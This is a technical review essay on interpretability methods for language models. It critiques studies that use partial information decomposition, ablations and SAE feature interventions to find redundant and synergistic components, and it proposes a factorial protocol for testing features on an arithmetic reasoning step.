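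The choice doesn't matter when one source, say X₁, provides no information alone, because R and U₁ are then both zero and anything that X₁ adds to X₂ must be synergy. Riedl and Rosas use similar reasoning for teams of people and AI systems, by looking at questions that the AI system can't solve alone and that people find hard.

A full decomposition also becomes impractical with six or more sources because the number of parts grows so quickly, so researchers often analyze sources in pairs instead. But this can miss synergy completely. For example, three fair coin tosses together determine whether the number of heads is odd, but any two of them provide no information about it.

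### A synergistic core in the middle layers

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) decomposed the activity of pairs of attention heads. Models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families generated 100-token responses to six kinds of prompt, including grammar corrections, simple arithmetic and creative questions. At each token, the researchers reduced every head's output vector to its length. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they did the same for experts, which are subnetworks that the model selects for each token.

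The two sources were the activity levels of two heads at one token, and the target was their levels at the next token. A time-lagged version of PID, called integrated information decomposition, sorts the information into PID's four types at each token, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of them: information that is redundant at both tokens and information that is synergistic at both. For each head, they averaged each part over all the pairs that include that head. Then they ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other.

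The middle layers were the most synergistic, and the early and late layers were the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually, so it doesn't follow from the architecture alone. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this pattern to the human brain, where earlier research found more synergy in regions for complex thought and more redundancy in sensory and motor regions.

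The ranks show where synergy is relatively high but not how much of it there is. Both rankings contain the same numbers, so the average difference between them is always zero. Even if redundancy far exceeded synergy in every pair, some heads would still rank as synergistic.

The formula may also give high synergy to unrelated heads. Suppose two such heads are each either weakly or strongly active, and each keeps the same level at the next token. The target then consists of two separate bits, one from each head, as in the last row of the table. In the time-lagged version, the usual form of the minimum rule sets persistent redundancy to the smallest amount of information that either head's level provides about either head's next level. This is 0 because neither head predicts the other. Solving the remaining equations gives 2 bits of persistent synergy, with negative amounts elsewhere to keep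 the total at 2.

Riedl and Rosas state that the study used the minimum rule, but the study's methods section gives a closely related rule, which takes the minimum separately for each value of the target and then averages. Both rules give 1 bit of redundancy for two separate tosses.

This calculation doesn't prove that the synergistic core is an artefact, since real heads influence one another. But the middle layers might score highly because their heads' activity is steady and independent. That could also explain why the study found that synergistic links form a network with short paths between heads, while redundant links form separate clusters. If any two steady heads count as synergistic, the synergistic network will be densely connected. A simple control would pair one head's activity in one response with another head's activity in a different response, where any synergy must be spurious.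 The methods section describes no such control.

### Disrupting and training the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also removed heads in order of synergy and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. In all four models they tested, this changed the probabilities more than removing heads in random order. They then added random noise to the weights of some heads. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell most when they added noise to the 25% most synergistic heads, less when they added it to random heads, and least when they added it to redundant heads.

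When reinforcement learning on MATH problems updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model scored higher if that half was the most synergistic. The advantage, measured by Hedges' g (the difference in average scores divided by the spread between runs), was about 1.4 over a random half and about 5.0 over the most redundant half. These values are imprecise because there were only five runs of each kind. They also don't give the gain in accuracy, since a g of 5 could mean a gain of 5 percentage points with a spread of 1 point or a gain of 1 point with a spread of 0.2. When the model learned from worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

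These results suggest that the score identifies heads that matter, but they don't establish that synergy is the reason. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers and the redundant ones mostly near the ends, so each comparison also compares layers at different depths. Comparing the selected heads with random heads from the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. Redundancy would explain why disturbing the redundant heads has a weak effect, but so would self-repair, or those heads contributing little.

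Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same time-lagged measure to Qwen3-8B while it solved GSM8K problems. The title and abstract of the first version, from March 2026, included a comparison with the brain. The revised version removes it from both and renames the synergy and redundancy scores "composition" and "preservation". The new names suggest less about brains, but "composition" still implies that heads combine information, even though two steady, unrelated heads would also get a high composition score.

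Zhang and colleagues again found the highest composition scores in the middle layers. They subtracted scores instead of ranks, so a positive result means that a head has more persistent synergy than persistent redundancy, at least according to the formula. Scores for the multilayer perceptrons alone changed gradually with depth, and the peak in the middle became clear only when they included attention. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell most when they removed the heads with the highest composition scores, less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the heads with the highest preservation scores. This matches the earlier order, but it has the same problem with depth.

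In other experiments, they gave the model sequences that follow the same rule in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a classifier to identify the rule from what a layer added to the residual stream for one set of words, then tested it on the other set. It worked best in the middle layers, where the current word was harder to identify. The middle layers therefore contain information about abstract patterns, although the classifier doesn't show how many features carry it or whether the model uses it.

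### Scores with a built-in sign

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, treats heads as players in a game and assigns a score to each group of heads. The experiments used 500 GSM8K problems with BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama. For each problem, Bouchaffra recorded the sequence of positions to which a head paid most attention and treated the whole sequence as a single symbol. The score for a pair is

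Hᵢ + Hⱼ − Hᵢⱼ

where Hᵢ is the entropy of head i's symbols and Hᵢⱼ is the entropy of the two heads' symbols together. This is the mutual information between the heads, which can't be negative, so the positive scores for every pair are not a discovery. In the game-theoretic framework a positive score stands for synergy, but two heads that share information could equally well be redundant. The score also has no target, so it doesn't measure what the heads provide about an answer.

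The values may mostly reflect the number of problems. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads scored 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. That is the highest entropy 500 examples can produce, and a head reaches it by producing a different symbol for every problem. Any two such heads have a mutual information of 6.215, even if their attention patterns have nothing in common. It would be unsurprising if the heads did this, because a sequence of attention positions is very specific to its text.

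Bouchaffra also reports that every group of three heads had a negative score, and interprets this as redundancy among the three. The same limit could produce these scores. In GPT-2's first layer, pair scores ranged from about 5.4 to 6.2, and head 1 had a lower entropy than the others. If heads 0 and 2 produced a different symbol for every problem, then any pair that includes head 1 would score exactly head 1's entropy, and the group of all three would score minus that entropy. The published score for this group is −5.403, which fits. (The general formula in the paper would reverse the sign of both kinds of score, but the published results follow the sign of the pair formula.)

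Bouchaffra then removed the heads with the lowest importance, defined as a head's own entropy plus half the sum of its pair scores. Removing 20% of GPT-2's heads this way raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same number at random raised it to about 38.0. When up to about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes raised perplexity less. If most heads are at the limit, each pair score repeats the entropy of the less varied head, so the ranking depends almost entirely on each head's own entropy. The experiment would then show that GPT-2 can do without heads whose attention varies little, whether or not they are redundant.

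### From activity levels to a reasoning step

In the triangle problem from the opening section, a head might copy the hypotenuse, 13, from the written reasoning, and in a similar problem it might copy 17. The two output vectors would point in different directions but could have the same length, so a record of lengths wouldn't distinguish them. Two heads might also both be more active on digits than on words. Their activity levels would then predict each other even if one copied the hypotenuse and the other copied a plus sign. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a vector's length can't capture all the information a head carries.

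The choice of target is just as important. Both time-lagged studies measure how well two heads predict their own next activity levels, but the target for a reasoning step should be an intermediate result or the answer. Suppose two heads both copy 13, and either one is enough for the model to reach 30, so their effects on the answer are redundant. If their activity rises and falls for unrelated reasons during the rest of the response, the pair could still score as highly synergistic. A high synergy score is therefore a reason to test two heads together, but very weak evidence about how they encode a particular step.

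A more relevant study could use the strengths of SAE features as sources and the correct intermediate result as the target, across many problems with different numbers. This would show whether the features contain the same information about the result, but not whether the model uses that information.

Riedl and Rosas make a good case for keeping the framework despite these difficulties. AI researchers use "synergy" for interactions between heads, for the gains from combining several agents, and for the improvement in people's performance with AI assistance. Without a common definition, these claims are hard to compare or dispute. PID provides one, and using it requires researchers to name their sources and target. Riedl and Rosas emphasise that the theory doesn't determine these choices, the timescale or the redundancy formula, so researchers have to justify them and check that their results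 hold under reasonable alternatives. They present PID partly as a vocabulary for interpreting simpler tests, which is useful even when the amounts can't be estimated.

Riedl and Rosas also distinguish detecting and locating synergy from identifying it as a cause. Rosas co-authored the study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, and he and Riedl describe the synergistic core as causally necessary for tasks that require integration. The ablations support the claim that the heads in the core matter, but showing that they matter because of their synergy would require controls for depth and steady activity.

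Riedl and Rosas conjecture that a model may be unable to combine many pieces of information while producing a single token, because it has a fixed number of layers. Writing down partial results would let it combine a few pieces at a time and look up the results later. CoT would then replace some of the synergy inside each pass with redundant copies in the text. They predict that reasoning models carry less synergy per pass than standard models, and that extra reasoning helps less on tasks that don't divide into successive steps.

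Comparing CoT and direct-answer runs of the same model would test the first prediction better than comparing a reasoning model with a standard one. The latter would be a weak test because the two models differ in their training as well as in how much they write. Neither of the time-lagged studies compares CoT and direct-answer runs of the same model, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues chose the model for their training experiment partly because it answers without CoT.

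### Repetition between written steps

PID can also take the written steps as its sources. *Interpreting Chain-of-thought Reasoning via Partial Information Decomposition*, by Halder, Zhang and Dutta, introduced SLIDER, which compares consecutive steps. A later paper by Halder and colleagues compares each step with all the steps before it. Both papers use the final answer as the target.

A single solution provides only one example, so Halder and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini produce up to 50 versions with different numbers and the same sequence of steps. A small text-embedding model converts the current step, the earlier steps and the answer into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts each of the three into 10 groups. Halder and colleagues then estimate the parts of the information from how often the groups occur together, using Bertschinger's formula. Their index of repetition for a step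 is

R − η · max(U, S)

where R is what the step and the earlier text both provide about the answer, U is what only the step provides, and S is what the two provide together. The constant η is at least 1. With η = 1.25, a step with R = 1, U = 0.3 and S = 0.6 has an index of 0.25. A positive index marks a step as repetitive.

On PRMBench, a dataset in which annotators marked redundant steps, the index classified 61.9% of steps correctly. Comparing the embeddings directly was correct for 51.6%, and an earlier measure of information gain for 48.4%. One difficulty for the index is that 50 versions have to cover up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations of groups. With so few examples, chance patterns can look like information, especially in combinations of two sources, so synergy would be exaggerated.

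Halder and colleagues also count the repetitive steps in each solution and find that the count rises with length. For GSM8K solutions, the rank correlation was 0.95 for a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. But longer solutions usually have more steps, so the correlation would be high even if a fifth of the steps were repetitive at every length. The proportion of repetitive steps would better measure whether long solutions are more repetitive. The same problem affects an experiment in which a model learned to write shorter solutions from examples with low counts, since those examples were probably shorter.

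Repetition in the text is also separate from redundancy between internal features. A model might write the hypotenuse once but represent it with twenty features, any one of which is enough to recover it. Or it might write "13" in three steps and represent it each time with two features that are both needed to recover it. SLIDER can't distinguish these cases because its vectors come from a separate embedding model, not from the activations of the model that did the reasoning.

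Repetition also doesn't show whether a step affects the answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues test this with a method called AttriCoT in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). They delete one sentence or step at a time from the question and the finished reasoning, and measure how the log-probabilities of the later steps and the answer change. They then fit an additive model, in which each earlier step raises or lowers the log-probability of a later one by a fixed amount.

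The scores were checked by deleting the highest-ranked steps together and measuring the area under the curve of lost log-probability. On GSM8K, with an R1-trained Llama model, AttriCoT's area was 231, compared with 196 for the best version of an earlier method that masks sentences. AttriCoT is therefore better at finding steps that the later text depends on.

Deleting steps one at a time misses the importance of a repeated step, just as removing features one at a time misses the importance of a redundant pair. If the reasoning states twice that the hypotenuse is 13, and the model needs only one of the statements, both get a score near zero. SLIDER could mark the second statement as repetitive, but it couldn't show that the model needs one of the two.

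Wei and colleagues tested a second version of AttriCoT that also deletes random pairs of steps, but this increased the area only from 231 to 232. It deletes about as many pairs as there are steps, so with 100 steps, any particular one of the 4,950 pairs has about a 2% chance of being deleted. Even if the method deleted both statements of the hypotenuse, the additive model would divide the loss between their individual scores. Wei and colleagues note that this model could instead include logical combinations of steps, which would allow a separate score for "at least one of these two". That score would show that the language model reads the hypotenuse from the text, but not how many features carry the number from there to the answer.

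## Testing features singly and together

A causal test of whether two features are redundant has to measure the answer with neither feature present, with each one alone, and with both. Statisticians call this a factorial test. Wang and colleagues ran all four combinations for two groups of SAE features, but none of the CoT studies described so far did so for a pair of individual features.

### Four combinations in two settings

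For features A and B, the test starts from the direct-answer run and inserts A alone, B alone, then both. It then starts from the CoT run and removes A alone, B alone, then both, resetting each removed feature to its direct-answer value. For each starting run, the unaltered result and the three altered results are the four values needed to calculate the interaction.

The two settings differ only in the remaining features, which keep their direct-answer values in the first and their CoT values in the second. If a third feature C is another copy of A and B, the interaction is −2 in the direct-answer run but 0 in the CoT run. If the answer needs A, B and C together, the interaction is 0 in the direct-answer run and +2 in the CoT run. A difference between the settings therefore suggests that A and B interact with a feature outside the tested pair.

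When A is in an earlier layer than B, the experimenter has to set the values of both features in every run. Suppose A affects the answer only through B. If B can change in response to A, inserting A, B or both gives the full gain, so the features look redundant, while removing A, B or both causes the full loss, so they look synergistic. Holding B at its direct-answer value while inserting A gives no gain, and the interaction is correctly measured as 0.

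Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Removing any of these parts breaks the completion, but inserting the neuron's activation restores it, because the neuron has already combined the two words. A late feature can seem sufficient for the same reason, so testing for sufficiency is more informative in a layer before the model combines the relevant information.

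Researchers should calculate the interaction for each problem and then average the results. Resampling the problems many times (a bootstrap) gives a confidence interval for the average. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 1.5 across 200 problems, the 95% interval is about ±0.21, so an estimate of −0.5 is clearly negative. An estimate of 0.1 supports additivity only if the researchers decided beforehand which interactions are too small to matter. If they set the limit at ±0.4, this estimate would support additivity because its interval, −0.11 to 0.31, falls within the limit. Plotting the individual values is also useful because an average of 0 could come from a mix of problems at −2 and +2.

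### Sorting connections into gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues compare insertion and removal across a whole circuit by searching GPT-2 Small for important connections between components with each method. They label a connection AND if only removal finds it, OR if only insertion finds it, and additive if both do.

Researchers checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same component while the model worked out which of two people receives something. For AND connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR connections, removing one had little effect. For additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a component almost always came from parts with the same function, as expected of redundant encoding, while the AND connections typically came from parts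 with different functions, as expected of complementary encoding.

The labels depend on how strict each search is. If the removal search keeps many more connections, some additive ones will appear only on its list and be labeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two lists equally long, but equal length doesn't guarantee equal sensitivity. The proportions also varied with the search method. One method found nearly equal numbers of the three types, and another found far more additive connections. The labels are most useful for choosing which connections to put through the full factorial test.

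### Groups with too many pairs

Testing each component against a whole set avoids having to test every pair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with attention heads in GPT-2 Small. For "When Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three main heads help produce "Mary", and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. Removing the main heads changed the 2.57-logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

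Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each of the other heads, once with the main heads intact and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth, damage and change in the output, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups emerged only when the main heads were missing.

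The same comparison would work for SAE features. Measured in logits or log-odds, the growth in a feature's removal effect is the negative of its interaction with the removed set. Growth indicates redundancy or suppression, and shrinkage indicates synergy. Gong and colleagues prove that the change is the sum of the interactions of every order between the component and the set. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, but positive and negative interactions can cancel in this sum.

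*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* estimates the effects of all the feature pairs in a group at once. For each prompt, it takes the 16 strongest SAE features at one position and measures the output when it keeps or removes each of 384 random subsets of them. It fits two models to 256 of these subsets and tests them on the other 128. The first model gives each feature a fixed effect, and the second adds a term for each of the 120 pairs.

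Across three language models and six tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, predictions from single features had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured outputs, and adding pairs raised it to 0.996. The effects of the strongest features were therefore close to additive, but none of these tasks involves written reasoning. In the paper's steering experiments on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, adding pairs raised the correlation much more, from 0.587 to 0.779.

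The paper's main score is the share of output variance that the first model leaves unexplained. This share is one third for both the redundant pair and the synergistic pair in the opening section's table, so the score measures the amount of interaction but not its sign, which comes from the pair terms.

Random subsets can also miss extreme cases. Each subset includes a given feature with a probability of one half. If all 16 features are copies and any one is enough, the output changes only when all 16 are missing, which happens in one of 65,536 subsets on average. A sample of 384 subsets has about a 0.6% chance of including one with all 16 missing. If it includes none, the output never varies and the estimated score is 0, just as for additive features. A condition that needs all 16 features is equally hard to detect. Kim and Park reduce this problem in their robot experiments by sampling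 backgrounds of every size equally often, which makes nearly empty and nearly full sets common.

### When the sign depends on the scale

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.01 with neither feature, 0.10 with either one alone and 0.50 with both. The table gives the interaction on three scales. Log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability. The last column gives what the probability with both features would be if their effects were additive on that scale.

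| Scale | Neither | Either one | Both | Interaction | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.31 | 0.19 |
| Log-probability | −4.61 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.00 |
| Log-odds | −4.60 | −2.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.55 |

The pair is synergistic when its effect is measured in probability and redundant when the same effect is measured in log-probability. To be additive in log-probability, the two features together would have to make the answer certain, which is a very demanding standard when each alone raises the answer's probability to 10%. In log-odds, the pair is close to additive.

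Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because each component adds to the residual stream, so its effect on the difference between two logits is roughly additive. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can mislead when the model starts out confident in a wrong answer, because any disturbance that makes the model less certain then narrows the gap between the two logits, even if it carries no information about the right answer. Reporting the right answer's log-probability as well would reveal this.

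Log-odds or the logit difference is therefore a sensible main scale, if the researcher chooses it before seeing the results. A report should also give the average probability for each of the four combinations and the interaction on the other scales. If the interaction changes sign between scales, the conclusion should name the scale, as in "redundant in log-probability".

For some patterns of results, the interaction between two features has the same sign on every scale that preserves the order of the probabilities. The interaction is always negative if either feature alone raises the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.50 and adding the other changes nothing. It is always positive if neither feature helps alone but both together do. Claims about redundancy or synergy are strongest when the results come close to one of these patterns.

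### Controls and the errors they prevent

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Encode both runs with the same SAE | Copying a strength into an unrelated feature |
| Run the SAE without changing any features | Crediting the features with an effect of imperfect reconstruction |
| Draw random features from those active in either run | Comparing the chosen features with a control that changes nothing |
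| Match the size of the change to the activation | Mistaking general disruption for the loss of specific information |
| Select features on some problems and test them on others | Reporting a pair that stood out by chance |
| Repeat the test with SAEs trained from different random starting values | Mistaking an accident of one dictionary for a property of the model |
| Intervene at several positions within the written reasoning | Testing before the model has computed a result, or while it can still read the result elsewhere |
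| Check whether later components compensate | Mistaking self-repair for a copy that the model was already using |

The patch curves in the study by Chen, Plaat and van Stein are hard to interpret, mainly because the study did not report the first two controls. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) compares three runs for each sentence, all with the SAE active. The first run changes no features, the second removes the chosen features, and the third removes a random set of the same size. The paper also requires the removal to affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. A study of arithmetic could similarly check that removing its chosen features does not affect how the model handles unrelated text.

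*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* handles reconstruction error more directly by adding the SAE's original error back after changing the features. If no feature changes, the activation is then exactly the original. This case is still worth running, because any change in the output would indicate a bug.

Matching the size of the change matters especially for joint removal. Suppose damage grows with the square of the distance an activation moves in any direction. Removing two equally strong features at right angles then does twice the damage of removing one. If the features are parallel, removing both moves the activation twice as far and does four times the damage. This exceeds the sum of the separate losses, so it looks like redundancy. Random pairs should therefore match the chosen pair in the angle between the features as well as in their strengths.

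Even a small change can produce an activation that never occurs naturally, particularly when features are redundant. If A and B are always active together, the model never normally encounters one without the other. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that such activations can switch on "hidden pathways", which are inactive in normal runs but affect the output after an intervention.

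*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks whether a patched activation is unusual by measuring its distance from the average unaltered activation, relative to the usual spread in each direction. By default, it flags distances above 2. That threshold seems far too low for activations with many dimensions. If an activation consists of 2,560 numbers that follow a normal distribution, its distance is typically about 51. It would be better to base the threshold on the distances of unaltered activations, for example their 99th percentile.

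Testing on separate problems is essential after a search over pairs of features, because a large estimated interaction can arise by chance. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and even if no pair interacts, the largest estimated interaction will typically be almost four standard errors from zero.

Disagreement between dictionaries is one reason to repeat the test with several SAEs. Another is that the amount of interaction depends on how the dictionary divides the information in the activations. *Behavioral Compositionality* rotated its 16 features into new directions that span the same space and have the same sum. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median share of variance that single effects left unexplained rose from 2% to 12%, although the language model and the information in the activations were the same.

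To check for self-repair, an experimenter can remove a feature while holding suspected backups at their original outputs. If the loss is larger than when the backups are free to change, they were compensating. Gong and colleagues did this with the heads they had identified, and Mary's lead over John fell sharply. If a copy was already active, holding it at its original output would change nothing, and the loss would stay small until the experimenter removed the copy too.

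### The dispute over subspace patching

An insertion can also succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) with a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

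Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and an experimenter patches in activations from a run with an input of 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units does too. This replaces their sum, 1, with the other run's sum, 5, and leaves their difference at 1, so the hidden units become (3, 2, 1). The variation in the useless first unit has activated the dormant second one, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

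Inserting only one direction at a time would suggest that the network has two sufficient copies, when it uses only one. Inserting both at once gives (3, 2, 5) and an output of 9, whereas a complete transfer should produce 5. Joint insertion therefore reveals the miscount here, although log-probability might not show it because it could level off.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, in the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. This direction was meant to encode the order of the two names. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name took the lead on average.

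| Patch | Layer 8 perceptron | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore eliminated most of the effect in the multilayer perceptron. Patching the whole activation slightly favored the right name. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction worked by activating a dormant pathway. They found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the perceptron's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that a successful patch along a trained direction doesn't establish what the layer normally does. They recommend searching for such directions in the residual stream, because information from that position must pass through it to reach later layers.

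In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine distributed representation can include parts that later computation ignores, so a direction isn't necessarily spurious if its effect disappears when those parts are removed. When they apply the test to the third unit of the copying network, the relevant part of that direction retains only 20% of the effect, although this unit does all the copying.

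That figure depends on leaving the relevant part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it to unit length would make the loss larger, but in this network rescaling restores the full effect. It also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer. Without rescaling, the misleading direction retains 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in the copying network, although not quite for the reason they give. The perceptron in GPT-2 has many more output directions, so the test won't necessarily fail there.

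Wu and colleagues also dispute measuring an effect by how much it reduces the right name's lead. The trained direction in the perceptron removed 46.7% of that lead but changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505, lowering that to 0.5025 removes about half of its lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a single component rarely decides the answer and that three components with such an effect would change it.

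Wu and colleagues found that directions trained on single heads in layer 8 changed the answer in 0% of cases, and two of the most important heads together changed it in less than 20%. They suggest the heads have to act together. But counting changed answers can make additive effects look synergistic, because an answer changes only when the combined effect is large enough.

Both groups' main findings in GPT-2 were that the residual stream has a strong direction for name order and that intervening on the perceptron changes almost no answers. Wu and colleagues also criticise Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. That objection applies to any method that optimises an intervention, including a search for the best set of SAE features.

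### A protocol for one arithmetic step

A suitable step in the triangle problem is adding the three sides once the model has the hypotenuse. More than 300 right triangles have whole-number sides and a perimeter under 1,000. Half can be used to choose features and half to test them, with scaled copies such as 5-12-13 and 10-24-26 kept in the same half. Each perimeter should be a single token in the model's vocabulary.

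In the CoT run, the written reasoning ends with "so the hypotenuse is 13. The perimeter is". In the direct-answer run, the question leads straight to "The perimeter is". Both runs therefore end with the same token and call for the same answer. The experimenter encodes both activations at that token with one SAE, in a middle layer, and uses the first half of the triangles to choose A and B, which can be single features or small groups. There are three hypotheses:

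- Redundant: A and B both carry the hypotenuse, and the later layers need only one of them.
- Additive: A and B supply separate evidence for the perimeter.
- Synergistic: A carries the hypotenuse and B carries the sum of the legs, and the later layers need both.

The main experiment measures the four combinations in each of the two settings, in log-odds, on the second half of the triangles. In the table, G is the joint effect of A and B, and "clear" means more than 20% of G, a threshold the experimenter sets in advance.

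| Hypothesis | Gain from inserting A, B, both | Loss from removing A, B, both | Interaction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | G, G, G | 0, 0, G | −G | A clear loss from removing one, or a clear shortfall from inserting one |
| Additive | Two shares, then their sum G | The same shares, then G | 0 | An interaction whose whole confidence interval lies beyond 20% of G |
| Synergistic | 0, 0, G | G, G, G | +G | A clear gain from inserting one, or a clear part of G surviving the removal of one |

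If joint insertion works but joint removal causes no loss, the CoT run probably contains another copy. The written "13" is an obvious candidate, since later layers can still read it. The experimenter can test this by repeating the removal while also blocking attention to that token. If a loss appears, the text was acting as a backup. Repeating the main experiment at the "13" would test the features before they reach the final position.

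The interaction doesn't show what A and B represent, so a second experiment replaces them with features from a different triangle, such as 8-15-17, which has a perimeter of 40. If A represents the hypotenuse and B the sum of the legs, replacing A in the CoT run for 5-12-13 should change the answer from 30 to 5 + 12 + 17 = 34. Replacing B should change it to 8 + 15 + 13 = 36, and replacing both should change it to 40. If A and B are copies of the hypotenuse, replacing both should give 34. Replacing only one would leave two conflicting copies, so we can't firmly predict the answer in that case.

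If swapping only one feature changes the answer from 30 to 40, that suggests the feature carries the finished perimeter. If the answer stays at 30 after both swaps, despite a large effect in the main experiment, that suggests A and B mostly signal that a number should come next. Either result would refute the proposed account of what A and B encode, even if the interaction had the predicted sign.

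The experimenter should run the same combinations with random pairs of active features, matched to A and B in strength and angle, and repeat the protocol with SAEs trained from different starting values. If A and B have no more effect than the matched pairs, all three hypotheses fail, because there is no joint effect for them to explain.
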